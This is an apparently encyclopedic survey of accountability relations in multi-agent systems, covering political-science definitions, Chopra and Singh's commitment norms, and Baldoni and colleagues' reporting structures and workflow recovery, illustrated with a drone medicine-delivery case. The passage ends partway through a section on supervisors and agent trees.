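# Accountability between agents in multi-agent systems

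## What it means for one agent to owe another an account

Accountability between agents is an arrangement in which one member of a group of interacting programs and people must explain its conduct to another, who may question the explanation, judge it and act on the judgment. The idea comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens traces the word to bookkeeping and to 1085, when William I required property holders in England to render a count of what they possessed. The direction has almost reversed in modern political use, with officials accounting to citizens rather than subjects to the king. Computer scientists borrowed the idea once programs began to act without a person approving each step, and they still disagree about how much of it applies to software.

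A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals and interacts with other agents. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, software or human, that act in a shared setting and affect one another. If a single team designed the whole system, that team can write into every program what to report and to whom. In an open system, the agents have different owners and different goals, and no single team designed them all. A software agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Many political scientists instead use "principal" for whoever receives an account, which may be someone else.

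### A late delivery of medicine

Suppose a shop's software agent, S, hires a carrier's software agent, C, to deliver medicine by 17:00. C gives the job to D, an agent that flies a drone. A human dispatcher, H, may close air routes and has promised to notify C within 5 minutes of any closure.

H closes the route at 16:20. D knows about the closure at once but doesn't report it. H's notice doesn't reach C until 16:50. C immediately sends a van, which arrives at 17:20.

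A van that left by 16:30 would have arrived in time. If H had kept the promise, C would have known by 16:25 and the medicine would have arrived by 16:55. If D had sent a message when it learned of the closure, the medicine would have arrived around 16:50. Either message would have been early enough, and C acted promptly once it knew.

### The parts of the relation

Who owes whom an account in this case depends on relations that existed before H closed anything. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of the term, mostly in political science and related fields, and found much the same core in nearly all of them. One party gives another an account concerning some domain, and within that domain the receiving party has a right to demand information and justification and to impose a penalty if none is given.

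The account-giver is the party that must explain what it did and why, and its explanation is the account. The account-taker is the party with the right to ask for the account and judge it. Its recognised right to do so on a given matter is its standing, and the scope is the set of matters on which it has standing. Between C and S, the scope is this delivery, so S can ask why the medicine came at 17:20 but has no standing to ask which other shops C served that afternoon.

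Chopra and Singh, in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, derive standing from an expectation that the parties' shared setting recognises as legitimate. For example, a patient may expect a hospital to keep health records private, so a leak gives the patient standing to demand an explanation. Chopra and Singh write such expectations as directed norms, which are rules that run from one named party to another. A common source of legitimate expectations is a commitment, which is a promise or claim by one party to another that a result will hold if a condition holds. One example is H's promise that if H closes a route, C will have notice within 5 minutes.

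Lindberg derives two further requirements from the core. The account-giver must have some discretion, because an agent that only carries out another's will has no decisions of its own to justify. A parcel locker that opens when someone types the right code has no discretion, but C does, because it chose the drone and later the van. There must also be a standard to judge by, which is 17:00 for C and 5 minutes for H. The standard for D is less clear. D took on the job, so C may ask about its silence, but the facts include no promise by D to report closures. C therefore has stronger grounds for faulting H than for faulting D.

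An agent can owe an account to someone who is not its boss. Bovens points to courts and professional associations, which call people to account without having delegated anything to them. C did not hire H and cannot give H orders, but H owes C an account because H made C a promise.

The definitions differ on what the account-taker may do after judging. Bovens requires only that the account-giver may face consequences. He prefers this phrase to "sanctions" because judgments can be favourable, and because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without being able to formally penalise anyone. Lindberg does require the power to sanction, but only for a failure to inform or justify. On his test, S needs some sanction against a C that refuses to explain itself, but needs none against a C that fully explains a bad delivery.

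Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, widen the list with Gibbons's classification of remedies for public services. A remedy is any step after judgment that repairs harm or prevents it from recurring. It may be redress (getting the medicine there by other means), compensation, a guarantee of non-repetition (such as a new rule that drones report closures), or a sanction (a penalty on the account-giver). There is still dispute over whether a relation with no possibility of a penalty counts as accountability.

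### Information, debate, judgment

Calling an agent to account usually has three phases. Bovens describes them as informing, debating and judging, and Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, adopts them from him and from Richard Mulgan, another scholar of public accountability. Suppose S contacts C at 17:25. In the information phase, C states that the air route closed, that it learned of this at 16:50 and that it sent a van. In the debating phase, S can ask why C depended on a single source for news of closures and why it did not ask the drone where it was. C can answer, defend itself and bring up H's promise. In the judgment phase, S decides whether the explanation is adequate and which remedy, if any, to require.

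Schillemans offers some evidence that this picture is widely shared. He reviewed 210 papers from 40 journals in six disciplines, all with "accountability" in the title or keywords. Roughly three quarters of those that gave a formal definition stayed within what he calls a minimal consensus: accountability is about providing answers, it is a relation, it is retrospective, and it has these three phases. But only 53 per cent of the papers gave a definition, so the consensus covers 40 per cent of the whole set, and Schillemans remarks that some authors seem to forget their own definition soon after stating it. Cranefield and Oren report that Kaba counted 113 distinct conceptions in 217 articles in the neighbouring literature on non-governmental organisations. All these studies concern people and human institutions, so they don't establish that the three phases suit software agents, though the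 phases are abstract enough that most writers on agents have felt free to start from them.

Lindberg describes the relation as a sequence that begins well before any question is asked. The account-giver receives the power to decide and acts, the account-taker asks for an account, the account-giver complies or does not, and the account-taker imposes a sanction or lets the matter rest. For programs, Cranefield and Oren add the need to keep a record, which the political literature mostly takes for granted. A person who has to explain last week's decision can usually remember some of it, but a software agent will have only what it stored. The agent or its designer must therefore decide, before and during the task, what to put into the trace, the record of what the agent knew, considered and did. If C did not record when H's notice arrived, it would be unable to give its defence, even though the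 defence was true.

An accountability process that reviews past conduct can also shape future conduct. Bovens notes that many officials foresee a negative judgment and adjust their policies in advance.

### Who answers to whom in the delivery

Three accounts are due. C owes one to S because it agreed to deliver by 17:00 and did not. D owes one to C for the job it accepted, including its silence after 16:20. H also owes one to C because its notice came 25 minutes after the promised limit.

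C must answer even though it reacted the moment it knew. It can cite its quick reaction in its account, but that doesn't excuse it from giving one. Chopra and Singh (2014), in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, make the same point with a network provider, whom a customer may hold accountable for a lost connection even if an outside attacker or an equipment failure caused the loss. After hearing C's account, S may find no fault and still ask for a change. In an example from Cranefield and Oren, a contractor has followed every safety regulation and has no case to answer, but still receives a recommendation for additional safety measures to prevent another accident.

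S has no direct claim on D or H. Neither promised S anything, and S may not know that either exists. S therefore asks C, and C asks D and H. Bovens describes the same structure in parliamentary government, where ministers answer to parliament and civil servants answer to ministers, so everyone in the middle of the chain, like C here, both receives an account and gives one.

H's power to close the route does not by itself make D accountable to H. Bovens treats accountability as only one form of control, a broader category that includes orders, incentives and regulations of every sort. D must respect the closure, but it does not follow that D must explain its conduct to H.

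### Ideas that sit close by

Several other words do some of the same work, and writers on agents often swap them for accountability without notice.

Responsibility has two senses. Forward-looking responsibility means being charged with a task that is still to be done. At 16:00 D had this responsibility for carrying the medicine, before anything had gone wrong or needed explaining. Backward-looking responsibility means being a cause of an outcome that has already happened. It can exist without any accountability. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, repeats an example of this from Melvin Dubnick. Somebody on a bus leaves a seat empty, two strangers meet because of it, and they marry. Whoever left the seat empty is a cause of the marriage, but nobody may call that person to account for it. C is in nearly the opposite position, because it answers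 to S for a delay that H and D largely caused. Dividing causal responsibility between H and D is a separate problem, for which researchers have built formal measures.

Answerability is the duty to reply when asked for an account, whether or not a penalty can follow. Cranefield and colleagues give it a precise form, as an obligation with a scope and two time limits. Slightly simplified, it reads:

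ask(*q*) ∧ in-scope(*q*) → O( valid-reply(*q*, *δ*) < now + *r* )

When the account-taker asks a question *q* within the agreed scope, the account-giver has an obligation (O) to send a valid reply within *r* units of time. The reply must draw on the account-giver's reasoning over the last *δ* units, so *δ* also determines how long it must keep its records. With a reply time of 10 minutes and a window of two hours, a question that S asks at 17:25 obliges C to answer by 17:35 from records that reach back to 15:25. The formula contains no term for a penalty. Jonathan Fox, whose study of human institutions Cranefield and colleagues draw on, calls answerability without consequences "soft" accountability and uses "hard" for accountability backed by sanctions.

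Transparency is the availability of information, whether or not anyone in particular reads it. Bovens notes that school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports on individual schools online, though when he wrote there was little evidence that many parents acted on them. Such a school is transparent, but it is accountable only if a definite party can question it and pass judgment. Accountability still requires some transparency because, as Chopra and Singh (2014) point out, being accountable for something the account-taker can never observe would be meaningless.

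Traceability is the ability to tell who performed an action. Computer scientists have often called it "accountability", but Chopra and Singh object that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. If a nurse leaks a patient's file, a perfect log will show that the nurse did it, but the patient may hold the hospital accountable. If Alice gets Bob to act for her so that no log shows her name, she is still accountable for the requirement she violated. In the delivery example, a log would show that H closed the route, but S has no relation with H.

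### Inside the system and outside it

Most public discussion of accountable AI concerns organisational accountability, that of the companies and staff who develop and deploy it. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of the debate over bias in training data, which has pushed developers towards new norms of good practice. Cranefield and Oren explicitly distinguish this from accountability between agents. They set aside the human processes of developing and deploying AI and ask what it would mean for the agents in a multi-agent system, including people, to be accountable to one another. This distinction changes every part of the accountability relation.

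| | Accountability between agents | Organisational accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A software agent, or a person working inside the system | A company that develops or deploys AI, and its staff |
| To whom | Another agent, software or human, with standing | Regulators, courts, customers, the public |
| For what | Conduct on a particular task | Choices of data, design, testing and release |
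| When | After a task goes wrong, often while the system is still running | During development, at release, and in inquiries after harm |
| With what result | Redress, a changed plan or rule, compensation, a sanction | New standards, audits, fines, legal liability |

One event can call for both kinds of account. C may ask D why it kept silent at 16:20, and a regulator may ask D's manufacturer why it sold a drone agent with no routine for reporting closures. D would still owe C an account even if the manufacturer answered the regulator, and vice versa.

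In practice the boundary is not strict, because an accountability process inside the system can repair a fault that originated outside it. Cranefield and Oren tell a fictional story of robots and drones from many countries that bring relief after an earthquake. One drone falls from the sky in cold weather because its battery check ignored temperature, probably because it came from a warm country. The human operator responds to this design fault by sending every drone a better battery model and making its use compulsory. An inquiry into the manufacturer would also have been a natural response, but in the story the manufacturer answers to nobody.

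Because the members of such a system may be software or human, an account can run in four directions:

- From software to software, as when C answers to S, or D to C.
- From software to a person. In the earthquake story a supply robot explains to the operator why it took a longer route.
- From a person to software, as when H answers to C for the late notice.
- From one person to another inside the system. The operator in the earthquake story answers to a supervisor for postponing the drones' maintenance without consulting a technician.

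The last of these is already familiar to people, and the second is close to what many users want from any automated system. A human dispatcher having to explain a delay to a carrier's program is more unusual. Some writers deny that S, C or D can hold any position in an accountability relation, and would assign those positions to the shop, the carrier and the drone's operator instead.

That denial belongs to one of five views of accountability between agents. Some researchers hold that accountability is a right to demand an explanation, which S has against C because C committed to 17:00, whatever happened inside C's program. Others see it as a reporting structure for repairing failures, through which D would have told C about the closure in time for the van. Cranefield and Oren see it as a skill that each agent must have, so that C can judge what to record, S can judge whether asking is worthwhile,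 and the two can argue over the answer. On a more forensic view, accountability is proof of who broke the rules, such as evidence that H's notice came 25 minutes late. Still others hold that only people and organisations can be accountable, so the carrier owes the account even if software such as C passes on the messages.

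## The view that accountability is a right to demand an explanation

Chopra and Singh hold that a commitment to deliver by 17:00 is enough to give the shop a right to an explanation. They set out this view in 2014 and have refined it since.

### Where standing comes from

Depending on someone does not by itself give an agent the right to demand an explanation. Chopra and Singh made this point in criticising Tropos, a software design method that describes a system by listing who relies on whom for what. Someone who calls a meeting relies on the invitees to attend, but an invitee who never agreed to come owes no explanation for staying away. An invitee who accepted does owe one, even if they privately intended to stay away. Someone other than the absent person may also owe an explanation. If the organiser promised an important guest that a colleague would attend, the organiser owes the guest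 an explanation for the colleague's absence.

A legitimate expectation gives an agent standing to demand an explanation. In their 2021 paper, Chopra and Singh make legitimacy depend on the organisation that the parties share, which they call an Org. In one of their examples, the last person in a group to leave the room habitually switches off the lights. The others come to expect this, but whoever leaves last is accountable for the lights only once the group declares the habit a rule.

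An Org can be a hospital, a market or a club. It defines roles, and anyone who takes on a role accepts the norms that come with it. It may also hear complaints, but an Org that exists mainly in software usually can't coerce anyone. The most it can do is cancel a membership or pass the complaint to a wider Org. An Org can also be a party itself, as when a hospital signs contracts with its nurses. The idea of an Org goes back to *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999), in which every commitment has a "context group" that acts as a court of appeal between the two sides.

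Suppose the shop, the carrier and the dispatcher in the delivery example have all joined a city delivery exchange whose rules recognise delivery promises and closure notices. If the shop and the carrier disagree about whether 17:20 counts as late, they can then take the dispute to the exchange. Without such an exchange, or a law that serves the same purpose, nobody can say which expectations are legitimate. This is a limitation in open systems, where agents with different owners may deal with each other before they have joined any common organisation.

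### The form of a norm

Each of Chopra and Singh's directed norms has an account-giver, an account-taker, a condition and a result. Traditional logics of obligation leave some of this out. "It is obligatory that the medicine arrive" names nobody, and "the carrier is obliged to deliver the medicine" names only the carrier. Singh (2025), in *Norms and Organizations*, a set of university course slides, contrasts both with the directed form, which also names the party that may complain. A commitment looks like this:

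C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor is the account-giver and the creditor is the account-taker. Two norms in the delivery take this form, with the opening C standing for "commitment" and not for the carrier's agent:

C(carrier, shop, shop hands over the medicine, medicine arrives by 17:00)

C(dispatcher, carrier, dispatcher closes the route, carrier has notice within 5 minutes)

The dispatcher's promise passes through several states during the afternoon. Until 16:20 it is active but conditional. If the route had stayed open all day, the promise would have expired and the dispatcher would have owed nothing. The closure makes the condition true, which leaves an unconditional promise:

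C(dispatcher, carrier, ⊤, carrier has notice by 16:25)

The symbol ⊤ means "true", so there is nothing left to wait for. A notice at 16:23 would have discharged the promise. Once 16:25 passes without one, the dispatcher has violated the promise, and the carrier has grounds for complaint even though it won't find out until 16:50. For the carrier to check this, the exchange would have to show carriers when each route closed as well as pass on the notices.

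The parties can also change a commitment by what they say to each other, but only the debtor can create one. Singh calls a message "delusional" if the creditor uses it to announce the debtor's promise, so the shop can't impose a 16:00 deadline on the carrier by declaring that one exists. The creditor can release the debtor or assign its standing to somebody else, such as the patient waiting for the medicine. The debtor can cancel the commitment, perhaps incurring a sanction, or delegate the task. A debtor that delegates may remain answerable, which is why the shop can still question the carrier about a flight the drone's operator took on.

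Software can compute the state of a commitment from stored messages. In one of Singh's examples, a seller commits to ship goods within four days if the buyer accepts and pays at least 90 per cent of the quoted price within four days of the quote. A buyer orders a fig and a pear and pays for both on 2 June, but the seller ships only the fig. A database query lists the fig order as discharged on 3 June and the pear order as violated on 7 June. The violation triggers another commitment, to refund the buyer within nine days. The seller's original promise takes a few lines to specify, but the query that finds violations of it is 413 lines long, so a program generates the query.

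Even with good records, the parties can disagree about what is owed. Suppose Alice offers Bob jam for $12 and then cancels while his payment is on its way to her. Bob concludes that she owes him the jam, but Alice concludes that she owes him nothing. To avoid such cases, Singh's test requires that whenever the creditor's messages imply a commitment, the debtor's messages imply it too. The reverse isn't required, because a debtor who believes it owes more than the creditor expects won't disappoint anyone. Passing the test requires agents to tell debtors when a condition has been met and creditors when a result has been achieved.

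### Who answers to whom under each kind of norm

Both delivery norms are practical commitments, which are promises to bring something about. The debtor is accountable to the creditor if the condition comes true and the result does not. A dialectical commitment is a claim that something is true, and whoever makes the claim is accountable for its truth to whoever receives it. A seller makes one by claiming to own the goods. In some hospitals, a nurse makes one by calling a Code Blue, in effect claiming that the nurse's patient has gone into cardiac arrest.

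When one party authorises another to do something, the party that grants the permission is accountable to the party that holds it. If a factory owner authorises a client to visit a restricted site and the guard turns the client away, the client is entitled to complain to the owner.

Under a prohibition, a party is accountable to whoever forbade the act, as an employee is to an employer for revealing confidential information. Traditional logics treat a prohibition as the negation of an authorisation. Chopra and Singh separate the two because a technical device such as an access monitor can enforce an authorisation, but only social means such as sanctions can enforce a prohibition.

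A power is the ability to change norms. A purchaser who may cancel an order with notice can end a commitment, whereas a client who walks through a factory changes nobody's obligations. As with authorisation, the granter is accountable to the holder, so if the holder uses the power and it has no effect, the granter must answer for it. Powers can be narrow, as when a senior radiologist empowers a junior colleague to issue diagnoses after routine examinations but not when somebody suspects a tumour.

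The dispatcher's ability to close air routes is probably a power, because a closure changes what drones are permitted to do. If drones could lawfully ignore a closure, whoever granted the power would answer to the dispatcher.

### A hospital redesigned on paper

The longest worked example concerns patient transfers from the Emergency department to Neurosciences, which Abraham and Reddy described in 2010. The transfers took place in an academic hospital with 501 beds and 50,000 emergency visits a year. A physician enters a transfer order in the records software. Inpatient Access, the department that assigns beds, picks a bed and pages the charge nurse who runs the receiving ward. Once that nurse confirms, Inpatient Access pages the charge nurse in Emergency, who reports on the patient to the receiving nurse and arranges the move.

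The study found ten problems with this process. Chopra and Singh address each with one or more norms, and five of the ten are good examples of the method.

| What went wrong | Norm proposed in 2021 | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Patients often left Emergency with incomplete lab work | A commitment to complete it, and a power for employees to decline work beyond their capacity | Emergency to the patient, and the hospital to its employees |
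| Patients waited for hours because the Neurosciences nurse was not ready to hear the report | An authorisation to upload the report electronically | Neurosciences to Emergency |
| Wards failed to report free beds, in some cases because nurses near the end of a shift wanted to avoid an hour's work | A commitment to update the bed information as soon as a bed comes free | Neurosciences to the hospital |
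| Emergency saw a free bed in the tracking system and sent a patient unannounced | A commitment to notify Inpatient Access of the transfer | Both departments to Inpatient Access |
| The records software did not tell nurses that a physician had ordered a transfer | A commitment to notify departments of transfer orders | The IT operator to the hospital |

Several of these norms hold between departments of equal rank, which an organisation chart would not show. The patient is also a party with claims here, whereas in the original study the patient was treated as an object that staff moved around. In the last row, the norm applies to the operator, who must configure the software so that the notices go out, even though the software is the obvious thing to blame.

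No ward tried the norms in this redesign, and Chopra and Singh say that the ten problems might still occur, since nobody can force autonomous parties to comply. For example, wards were already supposed to report free beds, and a new commitment would not shorten the hour of work that nurses were avoiding. It would give the hospital clear grounds to ask why a bed went unreported, but only a trial could show whether being asked would change what a nurse does at the end of a long shift.

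The method also leaves the designer much choice. In 2014, Chopra and Singh addressed incomplete lab work at the same hospital with a commitment from Emergency to the receiving departments, and asked the hospital to monitor workloads. In the 2021 version, Emergency owed the commitment to the patient, and overloaded employees could refuse assignments. Both versions are coherent. The method makes a designer name an account-giver and an account-taker for every requirement, but the people concerned still have to negotiate who fills those roles.

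### Why a norm must be breakable

A norm, on this view, "must be violable", as Singh's slides put it. His example is a car insurer that wants to approve any replacement part costing more than $500. The insurer could have software block every such order until the approval comes through, which researchers call regimentation. Or it could state the requirement as a norm and leave the mechanic able to break it, which they call regulation:

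C(mechanic, insurer, part costs over $500, approval comes before the order)

If a mechanic urgently needs a part and nobody at the insurer is answering, the blocking software prevents the order and the car stays in the garage. Under the norm, the mechanic can order the part and explain afterwards.

Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, build on this distinction to argue more generally that "to be autonomous is to be accountable", and the other way round. An autonomous party is free to act as it pleases, even against the norms that apply to it. If nobody could call such parties to account, the result would be chaos, because a promise would give no one any claim. If machinery prevented every breach, the result would be tyranny, and there would be no decisions left to explain. Accountability therefore lets others tolerate a party's freedom, and the party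 has something to account for because it is free.

The claim that accountability requires autonomy is close to Lindberg's requirement that an account-giver have some discretion, and it is hard to dispute. The converse claim, that autonomy requires accountability, depends on an unusual meaning of autonomy. A hermit who answers to nobody is autonomous in the everyday sense, but Chopra and Singh regard autonomy as a social condition that exists only among parties with claims on one another. Someone who thinks of autonomy as the capacity to act without supervision can accept that autonomous agents ought to be accountable without accepting that they must be accountable to count as autonomous.

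Leaving agents able to break norms also means that a violation can increase trust. A patient may think less of a physician who misses an appointment, but may think more of the physician on learning that another patient had an emergency. Chopra and Singh also imagine that Bob breaks a promise to Alice not to share her data. She may trust him more than if he had kept his word if he shared it to save her life, but not if he shared it as gossip. Her trust depends on the account he can give. In the delivery, a dispatcher who sent the notice late while steering two drones away from a collision would have a better account than one who forgot. These examples appeal to common sense rather than experiment, though most people will recognise the pattern. They also help to explain why Chopra and Singh keep punishment out of their definition of accountability.

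If parties keep breaking a norm for good reasons, the norm probably needs changing. Chopra and Singh illustrate this with a hypothetical lender whose algorithm rejects creditworthy Black applicants even though it uses no racial criterion. A regulator calls the lender to account and finds that it broke no rule, did not foresee the outcome and was not negligent. The regulator clears it of wrongdoing, but the lender still had to explain itself because it was subject to fair-lending rules. The regulator can then close the loophole and require lenders to report outcomes every quarter.

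Harm can thus occur even when everyone follows the norms. Chopra and Singh mention the 2010 Flash Crash in the US stock markets, where the inquiry they knew of found no firm that had broken the rules and pointed to a complex pattern of trading. A system can adopt new norms in response, but only after the damage has occurred.

### Persons and organisations as the parties

The norms above name the carrier and the shop, although it was their agents, C and S, that communicated during the delivery. Chopra and Singh allow only persons and organisations to be parties to a norm. In 2014 they wrote that it makes little sense to call meeting-scheduling software accountable to the person who wants the meeting. An agent may do much of the work, but the norm binds its principal. This is an ordinary arrangement, as in their example of a stock exchange, where a member firm answers to the exchange for every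 order that its trading system sends under the firm's codes but may keep its trading algorithm private.

S may therefore send the question at 17:25 and C may compose the reply, but the shop is the one asking and the carrier is the one that owes the answer. D's silence after 16:20 becomes a matter between the carrier and the drone's operator, and the carrier can put itself in a stronger position for the next delivery by obtaining the promise that was missing:

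C(operator, carrier, drone learns of a closure, carrier has notice within 1 minute)

These papers are not entirely consistent in their wording. Chopra and Singh (2018) use "agent" for a machine and also write of agents being accountable to other agents, which could suggest that software can be a party to the accountability relation. Their lending example suggests otherwise, since the regulator questions the company and never the algorithm. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (2020), Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, including Singh, explicitly distinguish principals, who are people and organisations, from agents, which are technical entities that help them.

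More recent work takes the same position. In his 2025 course, Singh treats agents as active programs that represent principals, and contrasts this approach with work in AI that models software on a par with people and organisations. Research on programming such agents continues. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), for instance, deals with commitments for software agents designed around beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent that can reason about commitments may represent its principal better, but that ability alone does not make it a party to them.

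### What norms leave out

In 2018 Cranefield and colleagues complained that they could not tell whether Chopra and Singh thought accountability needed anything beyond existing techniques for reasoning about norms and commitments. Cranefield and Oren now object more firmly. They agree that norms and commitments matter, but argue that these capture only some elements of accountability, and that an agent that can reason about them has only part of what it needs.

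The delivery example partly supports them. From the carrier's commitment, S can work out that the medicine was late and that the shop may ask why. The commitment doesn't specify which of its records C should send, what S should ask once C has blamed the dispatcher, or whether the shop should want compensation or a better route-monitoring rule. The formula states the result the carrier promised but doesn't mention an explanation. The duty to explain a failure comes from the surrounding theory of standing.

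Chopra and Singh answered the 2018 paper, and their answer could also be used against the newer objection. Cranefield and colleagues had asked for agents that can explain their reasoning, argue about it and adapt. Chopra and Singh agree that these abilities are useful, but treat them as ways to build a system whose requirements the norms have already set. By design, a norm does not specify how each party must meet it, so that a carrier can replace its software without renegotiating what it owes the shop.

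They can also reply by adding norms. A duty to explain fits the same four-part form:

C(carrier, shop, shop asks about the delivery, carrier gives a valid reply within 10 minutes)

Further norms could cover keeping records or choosing a remedy, and other researchers write the duty to report as an accountability agreement. Chopra and Singh themselves suggest a second norm that commits the hospital to demoting a charge nurse who fails to mark a clean bed as available. Cranefield and Oren concede that many concepts around accountability, including answerability and keeping logs, can be treated as norms, and that norms also affect who is liable and which remedies are appropriate.

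That concession narrows the disagreement, which now centres on the words "valid reply". A norm can require a valid reply, but some person or program still has to compose it, and another has to decide whether it is acceptable. Chopra and Singh's norms may well be enough for a designer working out who should answer to whom, but a programmer building C also needs a method for choosing what C should say when S asks why the medicine was late.

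## The view that accountability is a reporting structure for repairing failures

An agent has to deliver a parcel, but a fallen tree blocks the only road to the recipient. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, use this case to explain why penalties do little to help a system when something goes wrong. The agent did what it could, so a penalty would neither improve its conduct nor get the parcel delivered. A report would help if it reached someone who could clear the road or send the parcel another way.

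On this view, accountability is the structure that carries such reports. The agent that runs into a problem often can't fix it or see how it affects others, while the agent that could fix it can't see what went wrong. Agents join an organisation to reach a goal that none of them could easily reach alone. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2019), in *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, had already pointed out that these organisations lack a systematic way to handle exceptions, the abnormal events that interrupt a program's normal course.

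This view draws partly on the United Nations Development Programme's accountability framework, which helps managers deal with recurring problems and learn from them. In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) argue that treating accountability as a search for a culprit is too narrow, because an accountable agent may have done nothing wrong. They also hold that a sanction can end accountability, since an agent that has been penalized no longer needs to explain itself.

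### Joining an organisation on known terms

The group's earlier work asked how an agent comes to owe an account in the first place. On many agent platforms, an agent takes on a role without knowing every goal that the organisation will later attach to it, and it may receive a goal for which it has no plan. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, argue that it is then hard to hold anyone responsible for the failure. The agent never agreed to the goal, and the organisation couldn't look inside the agent to see what it was able to do. Their remedy is ADOPT, a protocol for joining an organisation (the name stands for "accountability-driven organization programming technique"). It rests on five principles:

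1. All dealings for which agents may have to account take place inside a single organisation.
2. An agent can join only by playing a role that the organisation defines.
3. Before taking the role, the agent must know all the powers that come with it.
4. An agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent must be able to say what it needs in order to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject those terms.

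The agent and the organisation first negotiate over the role and then over each goal. When the organisation proposes a goal, the agent can refuse it or offer to pursue it if given certain provisions. If they agree, the organisation commits to supplying the provisions, and the agent commits to achieving the goal once it has them. For example, the drone's agent D could accept the flight on condition that it has an open route until 17:00. If the route then closed at 16:20, the organisation would have failed to supply what it promised.

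An agent that accepts an impossible goal must answer for it, because only the agent knows what it can do and the organisation has to rely on its word. An agent that names provisions that turn out to be insufficient has declared an impossible goal possible. It must also answer for any later goals that depended on the one it missed. But Baldoni and colleagues would not hold a bank teller accountable for handing over money during a robbery, because the teller had no control over the situation. The two verdicts are consistent if accepting a goal means claiming control over it.

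In a harder example of theirs, Carol hires Bob to spackle the walls of a room and Alice to paint them white afterwards. Bob has an open tin of dark spackle and uses it, so Alice would need twice as much paint as she expected. The authors leave open who should answer for this. Under a strict application of their principles, Alice would be accountable, because she accepted the job without asking for light walls. But most bricklayers use white spackle, as the authors note, so Alice had no reason to think of asking.

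### The right to ask and the ability to answer

The group's later papers define an accountability agreement, which has four parts:

AA(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*)

Once condition *r* is met, *y* may ask *x* for an account of the process *u*, and *x* must provide one. In *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2023) give the example of Harold, a bakery owner. A customer who has placed an order may ask him about the whole process, from kneading the dough to selling the bread.

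This right to ask and the matching duty to answer are the normative side of accountability. The structural side is *x*'s ability to give a useful account, which *x* has if it carries out *u* itself or can get accounts from the agents that do. Harold neither kneads nor bakes, so his agreement with the customer makes him accountable only if he also has agreements with his staff.

Baldoni and colleagues think the structural side distinguishes their idea from a commitment, which creates a duty but doesn't ensure that anyone knows enough to explain how it went. An agreement also promises less than a commitment. Harold agrees to explain what happened to the bread, but he doesn't promise that there will be bread.

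### A yoghurt line, event by event

To say exactly what an account contains, Baldoni and colleagues describe each process as a workflow in precedence logic, a notation that they take from Singh. Their example is an automated yoghurt line:

production = (takeCup ∧ enableFiller) · fillCup · putLid

A robotic arm puts a cup on a conveyor belt and a filler gets into position. The sign ∧ means both events must happen, in either order. The dots mean the remaining events must follow in sequence, so the filler fills the cup and then a packager puts on the lid. The sign ∨ means at least one of two alternatives must happen.

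After each event, rewriting rules compute what remains of the workflow. Once the arm has taken the cup, the remainder is enableFiller · fillCup · putLid. Once the filler is in position, it is fillCup · putLid, and after the cup is filled, it is putLid. Putting on the lid reduces the workflow to ⊤, which means nothing is left to do.

A workflow can also shrink to 0, which means that it can no longer succeed. This happens if the packager puts the lid on before the cup is full, or if a step fails. Every event has a complement, written here with ¬, and only one of the two can occur in a run. The paper doesn't work through a failed filling, but under its rules fillCup · putLid becomes 0 when ¬fillCup occurs.

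An account is a sequence of events that each matter to the workflow. It is evidence of a failure if those events, taken in order, reduce the workflow to 0. The account of the failed filling is therefore:

(takeCup, enableFiller, ¬fillCup)

A supervising agent can tell from this that there is an unfilled cup on the belt and that the filler is in position, but not whether the cause was a blocked nozzle or an empty tank. Baldoni and colleagues distinguish an account from the disturbance that led to it, and leave finding the cause to separate diagnostic methods.

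A recovery strategy consists of the events in the account followed by a recovery event. Suppose the recovery event here is clearLine, in which the supervisor has the cup removed and the line made ready for the next one. The designer adds this strategy to the workflow as an alternative:

production ∨ (takeCup · enableFiller · ¬fillCup · clearLine)

The same events now act on both alternatives at once.

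| Event | What remains of production | What remains of the recovery strategy |
|---|---|---|
| takeCup | enableFiller · fillCup · putLid | enableFiller · ¬fillCup · clearLine |
| enableFiller | fillCup · putLid | ¬fillCup · clearLine |
| ¬fillCup | 0 | clearLine |
| clearLine | 0 | ⊤ |

The run ends without a pot of yoghurt, but in a state the designer has chosen to accept. In the paper's example, the lids run out, the filler reports the shortage, and the supervisor's recovery event is to order more. Elsewhere, however, the paper makes the packager responsible for lids.

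### Why the recovery works

In a general proposition about robustness, Baldoni and colleagues prove that a workflow that can run to completion will also end acceptably when one part fails, if some account describes the failure and the designer has added a recovery strategy for that account as an alternative. In such a run, the failure and the recovery replace the failed part.

The proof depends on the meaning of ∨. A choice is complete once either alternative is complete, so it is complete when the recovery strategy reaches ⊤, even though the failed alternative has become 0. The proof then extends this to parts inside larger workflows, where other events come before and after the failure. If nothing fails, the original workflow completes as before. The proposition assumes that the recovery itself succeeds. A designer can add a recovery strategy for a failed recovery, and another in case that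 one fails, but can't keep adding them indefinitely.

Under this guarantee, the whole formula reaches ⊤ when clearLine occurs, even if the recovery event leaves yoghurt all over the floor. The designer therefore has to make sure that the end state is acceptable. The strategy in the table also covers only one order of events. If the filler gets into position before the arm takes the cup, the strategy becomes 0. The designer can avoid this by writing a strategy for the filling step alone, ¬fillCup · clearLine, which the proposition allows.

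### How accounts travel up a tree

On the yoghurt line, four agents are each responsible for one step: the arm takes the cup, a sensor enables the filler, the filler fills the cup and the packager handles the lid. The supervisor does none of these steps but must account for the whole of production to a user's agent, which may ask at any time. If the filling fails, the supervisor can clear the line only if it learns of the failure.

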